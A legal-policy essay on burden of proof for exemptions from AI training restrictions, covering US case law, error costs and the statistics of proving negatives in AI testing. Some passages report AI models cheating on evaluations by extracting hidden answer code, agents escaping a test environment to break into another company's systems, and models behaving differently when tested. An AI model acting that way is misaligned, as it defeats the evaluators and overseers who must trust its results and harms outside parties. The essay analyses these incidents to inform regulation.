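The vote was 5 to 4. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in one of the dissents that filters already existed when Congress acted and had not solved the problem, so relying on them amounted to doing nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004) reproduces the majority's answer that a court should compare the law with the other available and effective measures. The majority rejected asking whether the law adds something to existing regulation, because almost any restriction would pass that test.

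*Ashcroft* does not cover every law about children and the internet. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law under a more lenient test, which does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means.

Two cases about religion bear more directly on exemptions, because each began with a request to be excused from a general rule. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a small church wanted to use a hallucinogenic tea in its ceremonies despite the federal drug laws. The trial judge found the evidence on the tea's health risks evenly balanced, and the government lost because a federal statute on religious freedom placed the burden of persuasion on it. The government also had trouble explaining why it could make no exception for this church when it had long made one for Native Americans who use peyote.

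In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The statute the U.S. Supreme Court applied required the prison to show that refusing him was the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. The prison argued that prisoners could hide contraband in beards, yet it did not limit the length of the hair on their heads. Citing *O Centro*, the justices declined to accept the prison's assessment without question.

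The law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) notes that the prison already allowed quarter-inch beards for medical reasons and did not show that another quarter of an inch made a meaningful difference to security. The prison also did not explain why it could not allow half-inch beards when the federal government and most states did. An AI developer could argue similarly by pointing to a country that lets vetted companies train large models without serious incidents.

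These cases also do not require the government to prove that no alternative exists. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately in *Holt* that prison officials need not refute every less restrictive option, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group.

### The same developer, the opposite burden

A developer that applies for an exemption normally has to justify it. But if the developer sues to strike down the restriction and persuades a court that it limits protected speech, the government may have to justify the restriction.

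The alternatives also change. Under an exemption clause, the authority considers other ways to repair hospital software, such as smaller models. In a lawsuit, the court considers other ways to protect the public, such as security inspections or limits on who may use the model. An effective smaller model would defeat the application but would not help the government much in court, while an effective security inspection would help the developer with both the application and the lawsuit.

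Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether inspections would prevent theft as reliably as a ban. The authority would have to refuse the application, because the developer would not have proved that its run is safe. In a lawsuit under the *Ashcroft* test, the government would lose, because it would not have proved that inspections are less effective than the ban. That loss could free every developer from the restriction, so it might do far more damage than wrongly granting one exemption.

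A legislature can reduce this risk by testing the most obvious milder measures, such as inspections, limited access and smaller caps, before it passes the restriction, and by publishing evidence on why they would not be enough. In *Ashcroft*, the government's position was weak partly because Congress's commission had studied an alternative and preferred it.

### Does licensing a model restrict speech?

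This helps the developer only if the restriction affects speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who support restricting dangerous models, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one.

Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a license to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his program as speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, the version of a program meant for a machine to run rather than for people to read. Model weights resemble object code in that respect. But *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

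A developer has a better argument about what its model writes. People use language models to express themselves, and the First Amendment also protects readers, even when they want to receive foreign propaganda. The developer could add that a model only produces text, so an official who controls what it can do also controls what text it can produce. Safety requirements may also have side effects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. If narrow changes can spread this way, a test aimed at weapons might alter how a model discusses politics.

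Supporters of licensing reply that the authority wants to prevent dangerous conduct, such as building a biological weapon, rather than regulate opinions. Courts have upheld restrictions on software that helps people make untraceable guns, and on exports of software that simulates nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would probably survive a constitutional challenge, though they advise legislators to assume that models have strong protection.

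The government's burden depends on whether a court considers the restriction content-based. If it does, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and explain why each milder measure the developer names would not be enough. If the restriction is content-neutral, the government needs to show only that it is substantially related to an important interest. A training cap looks content-neutral because it limits the number of operations regardless of what the model will write. A ban on models that give instructions for making weapons looks content-based because officials would have to read the model's answers to enforce it.

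Preventing a catastrophe should count as a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even with training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium might face a much stricter test, under which the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban, which lists no exceptions in its summary, would therefore be easier to attack than a licensing scheme.

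### The *Freedman* safeguards

Licensing has its own constitutional limits. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state law that required theaters to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a system needs procedural safeguards, chiefly because a censor can suppress a film just by delaying a decision. Drawing on *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need them.

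If *Freedman* applied to AI models, a statute could not simply make the developer prove that it deserves permission to publish. An unexplained suspension like the one the US government imposed on Fable 5 in June 2026 would also be hard to defend. The conflict would be worst for publishing weights, where mistakes are irreversible and the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is strongest.

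A legislature could partly resolve this by dividing the burden of proof. The developer would have to hand over the finished model and its test results (a burden of production), and the authority would have to persuade a court that publication is too dangerous. The authority could carry that burden more easily than it could for a training run, because it would have a model to test. It would still lose some doubtful cases that it should win under the error-cost rule. If courts accept that weights are not speech, the legislature can put the whole burden back on the developer.

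Recent rulings have not settled the matter. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, that a chatbot's output is speech. In March 2026 another federal judge refused to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. MLex (2026) reports that xAI, the developer challenging the law, had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not that it was likely to win.

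The California judge used a commercial speech test more lenient than the one in *Ashcroft* and found that he did not have enough information to predict the result (excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He also criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). So to shift the burden under the First Amendment, a developer that sues first needs specific evidence of how the law affects its speech.

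xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes. The California law concerns disclosure rather than permission to train or release a model, but the outcome could still affect exemptions. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that laws requiring companies to publish information about their AI systems can face First Amendment scrutiny. An exemption clause that made applicants publish their test results might face a similar challenge.

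### Objecting to the hospital-software application

Under trade law's procedure, the developer would first have to make a prima facie case that attackers exploit flaws like those it wants to repair, that a run of 10^26 operations would probably find them, and that the obvious existing tools do not. Its tests of smaller models and commercial tools would be part of that case. Anyone who thinks the run unnecessary would then have to name a better alternative.

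The most likely objector is the competitor whose small models together found 170 of the 200 known flaws, since it wants to sell its product and already has test results. Makers of conventional testing tools have a similar motive. Hospitals know which flaws endanger patients but may prefer to get the new model. Independent security researchers have less to gain either way and may not be able to afford the tests. Other frontier developers could probably name good alternatives but might keep quiet because they want the same exemption later.

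An objector would need to know the exact purpose, the flaws a tool must find, the deadline and the budget. If the developer says only that existing tools are "inadequate", a competitor that objects can't tell whether finding 170 flaws would be enough. Some of these details would help attackers, so the authority might have to test the competitor's models on the secret flaws itself.

The developer has already shown that the competitor's models miss most of the critical flaws. Suppose a researcher then proposes that the hospitals' software suppliers meet to agree on a repair plan. This proposal is like the negotiations in *US – Gambling*, because nobody knows what the suppliers would agree to. A signed contract listing repairs and dates would be different, because the authority could compare it with the training run.

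The objector could make a stronger case by proposing the competitor's models together with specialists who review the systems patients depend on most. The developer would then have to show that this combination would leave too many critical flaws unrepaired or finish the repairs too late. If the developer had no evidence about the combination, it would not have met its burden.

Naming an alternative is easy, but testing one can be expensive, so an opponent could delay the project by proposing 50 tools. The authority should require some evidence with each proposal, such as a price, a delivery date and results on a sample of flaws. The competitor in the earlier example could demonstrate its own tool for $200,000, which is a reasonable cost for a company that wants the business. The authority could pay to test promising proposals from researchers who lack the money.

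Under the trade law rule, the developer would win if nobody objected, as the United States did when Antigua failed to name an alternative. That rule is reasonable between two governments that both have lawyers and an interest in the dispute. It is riskier for AI, because the people who would suffer from a stolen model may never hear of the developer's application for an exemption.

Silence can still be evidence that no alternative exists, but only if someone would probably have spoken up. Suppose the authority initially thinks a satisfactory alternative is as likely to exist as not. If an objector would name an existing alternative 90% of the time, silence raises the authority's confidence that there is none to about 91% (0.5/0.55). If an objector would do so only 30% of the time, silence raises it to about 59% (0.5/0.85). The error-cost calculation required about 70% for this application,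 so silence is enough only if an objector would name an existing alternative at least about 57% of the time.

The authority should therefore invite likely objectors directly instead of only posting a notice. It should also assign a small team of its own staff to object to every application. The team would know the available tools from earlier cases and could propose combinations that no single company sells. The team should not report to the officials who decide the applications, and its objections should go into the record so a court can check whether the developer answered them.

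## How a negative can be proved

An applicant that carries the whole burden of proof has to prove two negatives: that no satisfactory alternative exists, and that its model will not do serious harm. According to a popular saying, nobody can prove a negative. The journalist Tom Standage (2011) applies the saying to technology in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*. He considers it as impossible to prove that a technology does no harm as to prove that there are no black swans. In his view, people who look for harm and find none can only look again in a different way.

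In *You Can Prove a Negative*, the philosopher Steven Hales (2005) rejects the saying that you can't prove a negative. Hales points out that anyone can rephrase a positive claim as a negative, so if you can prove that you exist, you can prove that you are not nonexistent. Observation leaves some doubt about negative and positive claims alike. After a fruitless search for Bigfoot, the animal could still be hiding in the next stand of trees, and "All swans are white" looked like a sound conclusion until somebody found black swans in Australia.

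Courts take much the same view as Hales. The Court of Justice, for example, allowed "negligible" uncertainty about substitutes for lead chromate. Prospect's *Grayling's question* similarly describes proof outside mathematics and logic as evidence strong enough to make rejecting the conclusion irrational.

The saying is still partly true, because one working tool is enough to prove that an alternative exists, but finding five that don't work proves very little about a sixth.

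### Closed lists and open sets

The hospital-software developer tested five smaller models and commercial tools. Anyone can check the negative claim that none of the five does the job, because the list is closed and they can test everything on it. They can't check in the same way that nothing anywhere would do the job, because nobody has a complete list of the world's software tools, especially those that companies keep to themselves.

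Even a closed list takes more work than it seems. If the authority is 95% sure of each of five independent results, it is only 77% sure that all five are right (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A single run of a test may not make it 95% sure of its result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different random settings, and classified each prompt by its most common kind of response. A single run gave a different classification for about 7.5% of the prompts, so the paper recommends at least three runs. Five tools can also work together in 26 combinations of two or more, and a group of small models has already done far better on hospital software than any single one.

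If a law required certainty about the open set, every application would fail, but if it accepted any closed list, a developer could qualify by choosing five bad tools. Rules therefore usually require a diligent search, as the EU's code of practice does for outside evaluators and the methyl bromide criteria did for substitutes. Diligence is much easier to check than nonexistence, because a legislature can specify which product registers a developer must consult, how long it must invite offers and how it must test each tool, and the authority can then check whether the developer met each requirement.

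### What a failed search is worth

In *You look but do not find*, the philosopher Deborah Brown notes that science depends on treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence in certain contexts. Whether a failed search is good evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find.

Let *a* be the probability, before the search, that a satisfactory alternative exists, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it does. Suppose also that the search never mistakes a useless tool for a good one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that an alternative exists anyway is

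*a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *a*).

The formula can be worked through with 100 applications like the hospital-software one. If *a* is 0.5, a real alternative exists for 50 of them. A good search, with *d* at 0.8, finds the alternative in 40 of those 50 cases and misses it in 10. It also finds nothing in the 50 cases without an alternative. The authority therefore sees 60 failed searches, and an alternative exists in 10 of them, a probability of about 0.17. A poor search, with *d* at 0.3, misses 35 of the 50 alternatives, so an alternative exists in 35 of 85 failed searches, a probability of about 0.41.

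In the earlier error-cost calculation, the developer had to make the authority about 70% confident that there was no alternative. The good search would do that and the poor one would not, although both developers could truthfully report that they had looked and found nothing. (The value of an objector's silence follows from the same arithmetic.)

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the search:

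| Probability before the search that an alternative exists (*a*) | After a failed search with *d* = 0.3 | With *d* = 0.8 | With *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 44% | 17% |

If "negligible" doubt means no more than 5%, a developer that starts from even odds needs a search that would find an existing alternative about 95% of the time. An authority can base *a* on how often its own records show that a satisfactory tool turned up in similar cases. It will have no such records for the first few applications, so it should then try several values, since the choice matters only if it changes the decision.

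### Searchers with an interest in failing

A developer that wants an exemption hopes to find no alternative, and it can make *d* low without lying. A search succeeds only if the searcher considers the right tool and then recognizes that it works. Suppose the developer would consider a suitable tool 60% of the time, because it looks mainly at products it already knows, and would then recognize that the tool works only half the time, because it tests rival models with the default settings and gives up quickly. Then *d* is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A searcher that got both steps right 90% of the time would have a *d* of 0.81. If the developer would conceal any alternative it found, *d* is zero, and its report should not change the authority's mind.

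If the authority invites anyone to propose a solution, somebody is more likely to think of the right tool. Companies will put more effort into answering if there is money in it, so the authority or a group of hospitals could ask for bids to repair the software without breaking the restriction. The authority would still have to test what bidders offer, because they may promise too much. If the contract is attractive and no credible bid arrives, that is much stronger evidence than an unanswered notice on a website.

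The authority can also pay an independent team to search, as long as the team's fee doesn't depend on what it finds. If an alternative exists and each search has a 60% chance of finding it, two independent searches have an 84% chance between them. Starting from even odds that an alternative exists, the probability falls to about 29% after one search finds nothing and about 14% after both do. If the second team only looks where the first one did, the probability stays at about 29%.

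Comparing the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how much each one misses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the developer lists 10 tools worth testing and the independent team lists 12, with 8 tools on both lists. The developer found 8 of the team's 12, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of the tools that exist. Its 10 tools would then imply a total of about 15, of which the two lists together contain 14. This estimate is too low if both searchers relied on the same catalog, because they would then overlook the same tools.

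### How much a clean test record proves

An applicant may also have to prove that its model does not fail in some harmful way, for example by breaking a hospital program it was asked to repair. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

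Testers need about 300 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%. Small samples prove very little. In a check of an AI evaluation method, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false findings in 20 components, which still allows a true rate of up to about 14%. The paper had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so it could claim success, but only against that limit.

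The 3/*n* bound applies when testers see no failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for tests that produce some. Testers keep a running upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a failure they have not seen before, and stop once the limit is low enough. The limit holds throughout the test with high probability, so a developer gains little by choosing a lucky moment to stop. The method assumes testers draw inputs independently and at random from a stated distribution.

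A low failure rate may still be too high if the failures are catastrophic. If engineers make 100,000 requests a year, a rate of 0.01% means about ten failures. Engineers can probably catch and reverse ten bad repairs, but ten catastrophes would be unacceptable. To show that catastrophic failures happen in fewer than one in ten million requests, testers would need 30 million trials without one.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the security researcher Bandana Kaur calculates where such testing stops being useful. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, and asks when a clean record would at least double the odds in favor of the lower rate. Even a clean record over 100,000 prompts would not do so if the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that models help with biological or chemical weapons that rarely, because nobody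 has reliable figures. But if such help is that rare, developers need some other kind of evidence rather than a larger set of prompts.

Tests that can't rule out a rare disaster can still provide useful evidence about common failures. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean record over 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost 14. Even a record with one harmful answer would favor the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average.

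### Searching for a dangerous ability

Whether a model can do something is a different question from how often it fails. An authority can treat the first question as another search, in which *a* is the initial probability that the model has the ability and *d* is the chance that the testers would elicit it if it does. If *a* is 20% and the testers are poor (*d* = 0.3), their failure to elicit the ability leaves a 15% chance that the model has it. If they are good (*d* = 0.8), the chance falls to about 5%.

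Skilled testers can therefore prove more with a few attempts than a benchmark can with thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would produce a harmful result 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. A single failure by that team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm in a benchmark where the dangerous model's harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable model's is 0.05%. If a team would succeed equally often against both models, its failure would prove nothing, so authorities should test a team on models with known abilities before relying on its failure to find anything.

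### Why AI tests often break the conditions

The 3/*n* bound requires independent trials that represent actual use, and some of developers' published results don't qualify. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected results of zero or almost zero. Some of these count the challenges that a model solved, so a zero would mean that the model failed them all. One OpenAI result came from many runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google one allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Repeated attempts can show whether a model is able to do a task, but 300 attempts at one task are not 300 independent tasks. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of trials or explaining how it rounded the figure, nobody can calculate a bound.

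Better prompting or better tools may also reveal abilities that a test missed. Anthropic, an experienced developer, has admitted that it left basic techniques out of some tests. An outsider may find a better technique months after the authority decides, and can also retrain the model if the developer has published the weights. The authority should therefore treat a test that fails to find an ability as evidence only about what the model can do with the tools and effort used in that test.

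Test scores also depend on what counts as success. A model that breaks into a network in 5% of attempts would fail a test that requires it to succeed half the time. An attacker who can make 30 independent attempts with it would still have a 79% chance of getting in at least once.

Real use can differ from tests in either direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A test of one kind of work would give the wrong impression of how well the agents do the other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what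 models can do in practice.

If Naam is right, a benchmark would probably overstate danger. It would also be misleading about alternatives, because a small model that did well on 200 known flaws might do badly in a real hospital. A developer should not benefit from both errors by relying on generous tests for its own model and strict ones for its competitors.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so good behavior in tests may not continue in ordinary use.

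### A measurement too unstable for a legal finding

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

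METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

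Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. If the authority counted cheating as failure, OpenAI could show that its model was within the limit, since the top of the interval is 40 hours. If the authority counted cheating as success, the estimate would be more than five times the limit. If it left those attempts out, the estimate would still be over the limit, but the interval would run from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and an authority could not responsibly base a finding on one of them.

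The legislature could choose a scoring rule in advance, but the result would then depend on that choice more than on the model. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating. It also leaves out the model's ability to exploit bugs in the test software, which is worrying if the law is meant to keep attackers from getting a tool that exploits bugs.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable way to support a negative when one measurement fails, but the scores came from the developer, and one model can be an exception to a trend.

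Time horizon estimates can be wrong for reasons other than cheating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The estimated doubling time hardly changed, but a plausible systematic error would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 11.3 hours into about 5 or 26. The trend could help a legislature decide when to review its restrictions, but an applicant needs a finding about its own model.

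Safety margins are also hard to set when capability is measured by time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that kept models at a tenth of the dangerous level would therefore leave a much smaller safety margin if that level were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

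METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR staff did not find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, so strong coding results do not show that models are equally good at work that requires judgment. Longer tasks should show more accurately what models can do, but they take longer to run and check. Few testers would have the resources to run 300 tasks that each take a person two weeks.

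### What would be enough

| What the developer has to prove | Evidence that could be enough | Evidence that would not be |
|---|---|---|
| None of the listed tools does the job | Repeated tests of each tool and of promising combinations, with the same effort the developer plans for its own model | One run of each tool with default settings |
| No satisfactory alternative exists anywhere | An independent search, an open call with a real contract on offer, and an estimate of what both could have missed | The developer's statement that it knows of none |
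| The model rarely makes a certain mistake | Enough varied trials drawn from real work, with the acceptable rate fixed in advance | "0%" without a number of trials, or many runs of one task |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Failure at easier steps that the ability requires, even with skilled testers who can retrain the model | Failure at the whole task with ordinary prompts |
| The model will not cause a catastrophe | Tested limits on access and connections that would hold even if the model behaved badly | A clean record on any affordable number of prompts |

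The easier steps of an attack are a good test because failing them leaves a margin of safety. A model that can't identify a vulnerable program even with expert help is unlikely to carry out a whole attack on its own, whereas one that completes every step except the last might need only a slightly better tool to complete the attack.

The hospital-software developer cannot argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model is meant to find flaws. It has to show that the ability will not cause harm where the model runs. That is easier to prove when the users are 20 vetted engineers on an isolated network. Nobody can list everything a powerful model might do, but engineers can list most of the ways out of a network, such as its cables, its wireless devices, its user accounts and the people who carry equipment in and out. The list can never be complete, because the model may find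 a flaw in the isolation itself, so the authority should have independent experts use the model to try to break out of the network. If the developer later asks to publish the weights, most of this evidence about the network will no longer be relevant.

Before training there is no model to test, so *n* is zero and the 3/*n* formula gives no bound. The developer can offer tests of earlier models, forecasts based on those tests, and proof that its security works. It could also agree to pause at fixed points during the run and test the partly trained model, although an ability might still appear after the last pause. This evidence could justify a run slightly larger than earlier ones, under security that has been tested. Forecasts are weakest for a run far larger than earlier ones, which is also where the authority most needs them, so the developer would have to rely almost entirely on showing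 that the model cannot escape or be stolen.

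## Who holds the evidence and how an authority can obtain it

One argument for giving developers the burden of proof is that they know more than the authority does. This advantage is larger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

| Evidence | What it helps to decide | Who has it | Can outsiders reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | What the new model will probably be able to do | Developer | No, though purchases of chips and power hint at the size of a run |
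| Internal test results | How capable and well behaved earlier models are | Developer | Partly, if they can use the same models with the same tools |
| Incident records | Whether the developer can contain its models | Developer, and sometimes a victim | No |
| Failed attempts with smaller models | Whether the job needs the restricted run | Developer | They can repeat the experiments but can't learn which ones the developer tried |
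| Rivals' capabilities | Whether an alternative exists or a rival is close behind | Each rival | Only for models the rival has released |

An authority with enough money could train its own small models and test them on hospital software, but it could not recreate an incident, because models behave differently from one run to the next and the record of what happened exists only if somebody saved it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called that incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim yet. If it is right, an authority that relied only on the most famous incident would have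 seen very little of the record.

### When silence gives the developer away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that an authority may not have to force a company to disclose what it knows. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim. If the buyer treats silence as bad news, the seller reveals almost everything.

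Suppose every developer that applies for an exemption has run the same tests. The results put the probability that the exemption is justified at 90%, 60% or 30%, and each result is equally common. Each developer wants the authority to be as confident as possible that its exemption is justified, because a more confident authority attaches fewer conditions.

If every developer kept quiet, the authority would assume that each had the average result, 60%. A developer with a 90% result would therefore publish it. The authority would then know that any silent developer had 60% or 30%, an average of 45%, so developers with 60% would publish too. Only those with 30% would gain nothing by publishing, and the authority could infer their result from their silence.

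The argument fails if the authority cannot tell whether a result exists. Suppose that 30 of 60 applicants have never run the tests. The other 30 have, and their results put the probability that an exemption is justified at 90% for ten of them, 60% for another ten and 30% for the last ten. The untested projects are average, so their probability is 60%. The developers with 90% and 60% still publish, but the ten with 30% can stay silent because the authority cannot distinguish them from the 30 untested applicants. Its best estimate for a silent applicant is (30 × 60% + 10 × 30%)/40, or 52.5%. Under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, all 40 would get exemptions, including the ten that should not.

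A developer can also avoid bad news by not running a test. For example, an untested project might stand at 60%, and a test that the developer has to report might have a one-in-three chance of lowering that to 30% and a one-in-three chance of raising it to at least 70%. If the authority grants exemptions at anything above 50%, the project passes untested, and testing only risks a refusal. If the authority requires 70%, the project fails untested, so a cheap test becomes worth running.

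An authority can avoid much of this guesswork by naming the tests that every application must include. It can then refuse an incomplete application without deciding whether the developer withheld results or never ran the tests. But a developer with good results may also withhold them because publishing them would show competitors how it trains its models, so the authority needs a way to receive evidence in confidence.

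### Records, orders and penalties

Record-keeping has to come first, because an authority can only obtain records that still exist. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the largest developers and the licensed organizations that assess them would have to keep the unredacted assessments and supporting materials for at least five years. An exemption law should also cover abandoned experiments, since those show whether the developer seriously tried to stay under the cap. It should require a log of every large job on the developer's computers as well, so that there is evidence of a test even if the developer never reported it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has recommended storing records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

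An authority has less need for a power to compel evidence from an applicant, because it can refuse an application that lacks a document. It needs the power more for rivals and suppliers, who have not applied for anything, and for a developer that already has its exemption. The FRONTIER Act would give the licensed organizations that assess a developer timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, but the assessors would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their report and send the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would still choose and hire the assessors.

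If a party still fails to produce evidence, the authority can draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the evidence would have hurt that party. The classic English case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality.

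American federal courts are more cautious about drawing conclusions from lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that the records were unfavorable only if it finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An exemption law should drop that condition for records it required the applicant to keep, because intent is hard to prove and a developer with chaotic files would otherwise do better than a careful one. The presumption should not extend to documents that the developer had no duty to create.

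Confidential review lets a developer prove its case without publishing its methods. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. It also saw a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this material affected its conclusions.

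The authority also has to publish enough about its procedure for applicants to know what they must prove. In the United States, developers now let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before release, under a framework that the White House plans to keep secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable but wants public thresholds for them. Export-control rules for encryption had public thresholds, the key lengths that brought a product under control, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Secrecy also keeps opponents from checking the evidence, so the staff the authority assigns to object to applications should have clearance to see all of it.

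Penalties for false statements have to be large compared with what a developer could gain by lying. The FRONTIER Act would impose up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, including for material misrepresentations in a developer's response to an assessment. Suppose a false claim about smaller models wins an exemption worth $500 million and has a 10% chance of being exposed after a year. Even if a court imposed the maximum fine for every day of that year, the expected penalty would be only $36.5 million. Taking away the exemption and the model would deter the developer more. Managers would also fear prosecution, since knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

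The authority would discover most such lies only if an employee reported them. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It would probably not protect an engineer who reports that a small model successfully repaired the hospital software, because the report would concern an available alternative rather than a catastrophic danger. An exemption law should protect anyone who tells the authority that an application is false or incomplete.

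Employees have reason to be nervous about sharing information outside their company. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage others from talking to outsiders.

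### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

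Anthropic has come fairly close to this with one evaluator. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The architecture would matter to an authority deciding on a training run, because a more efficient design can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

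SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses.

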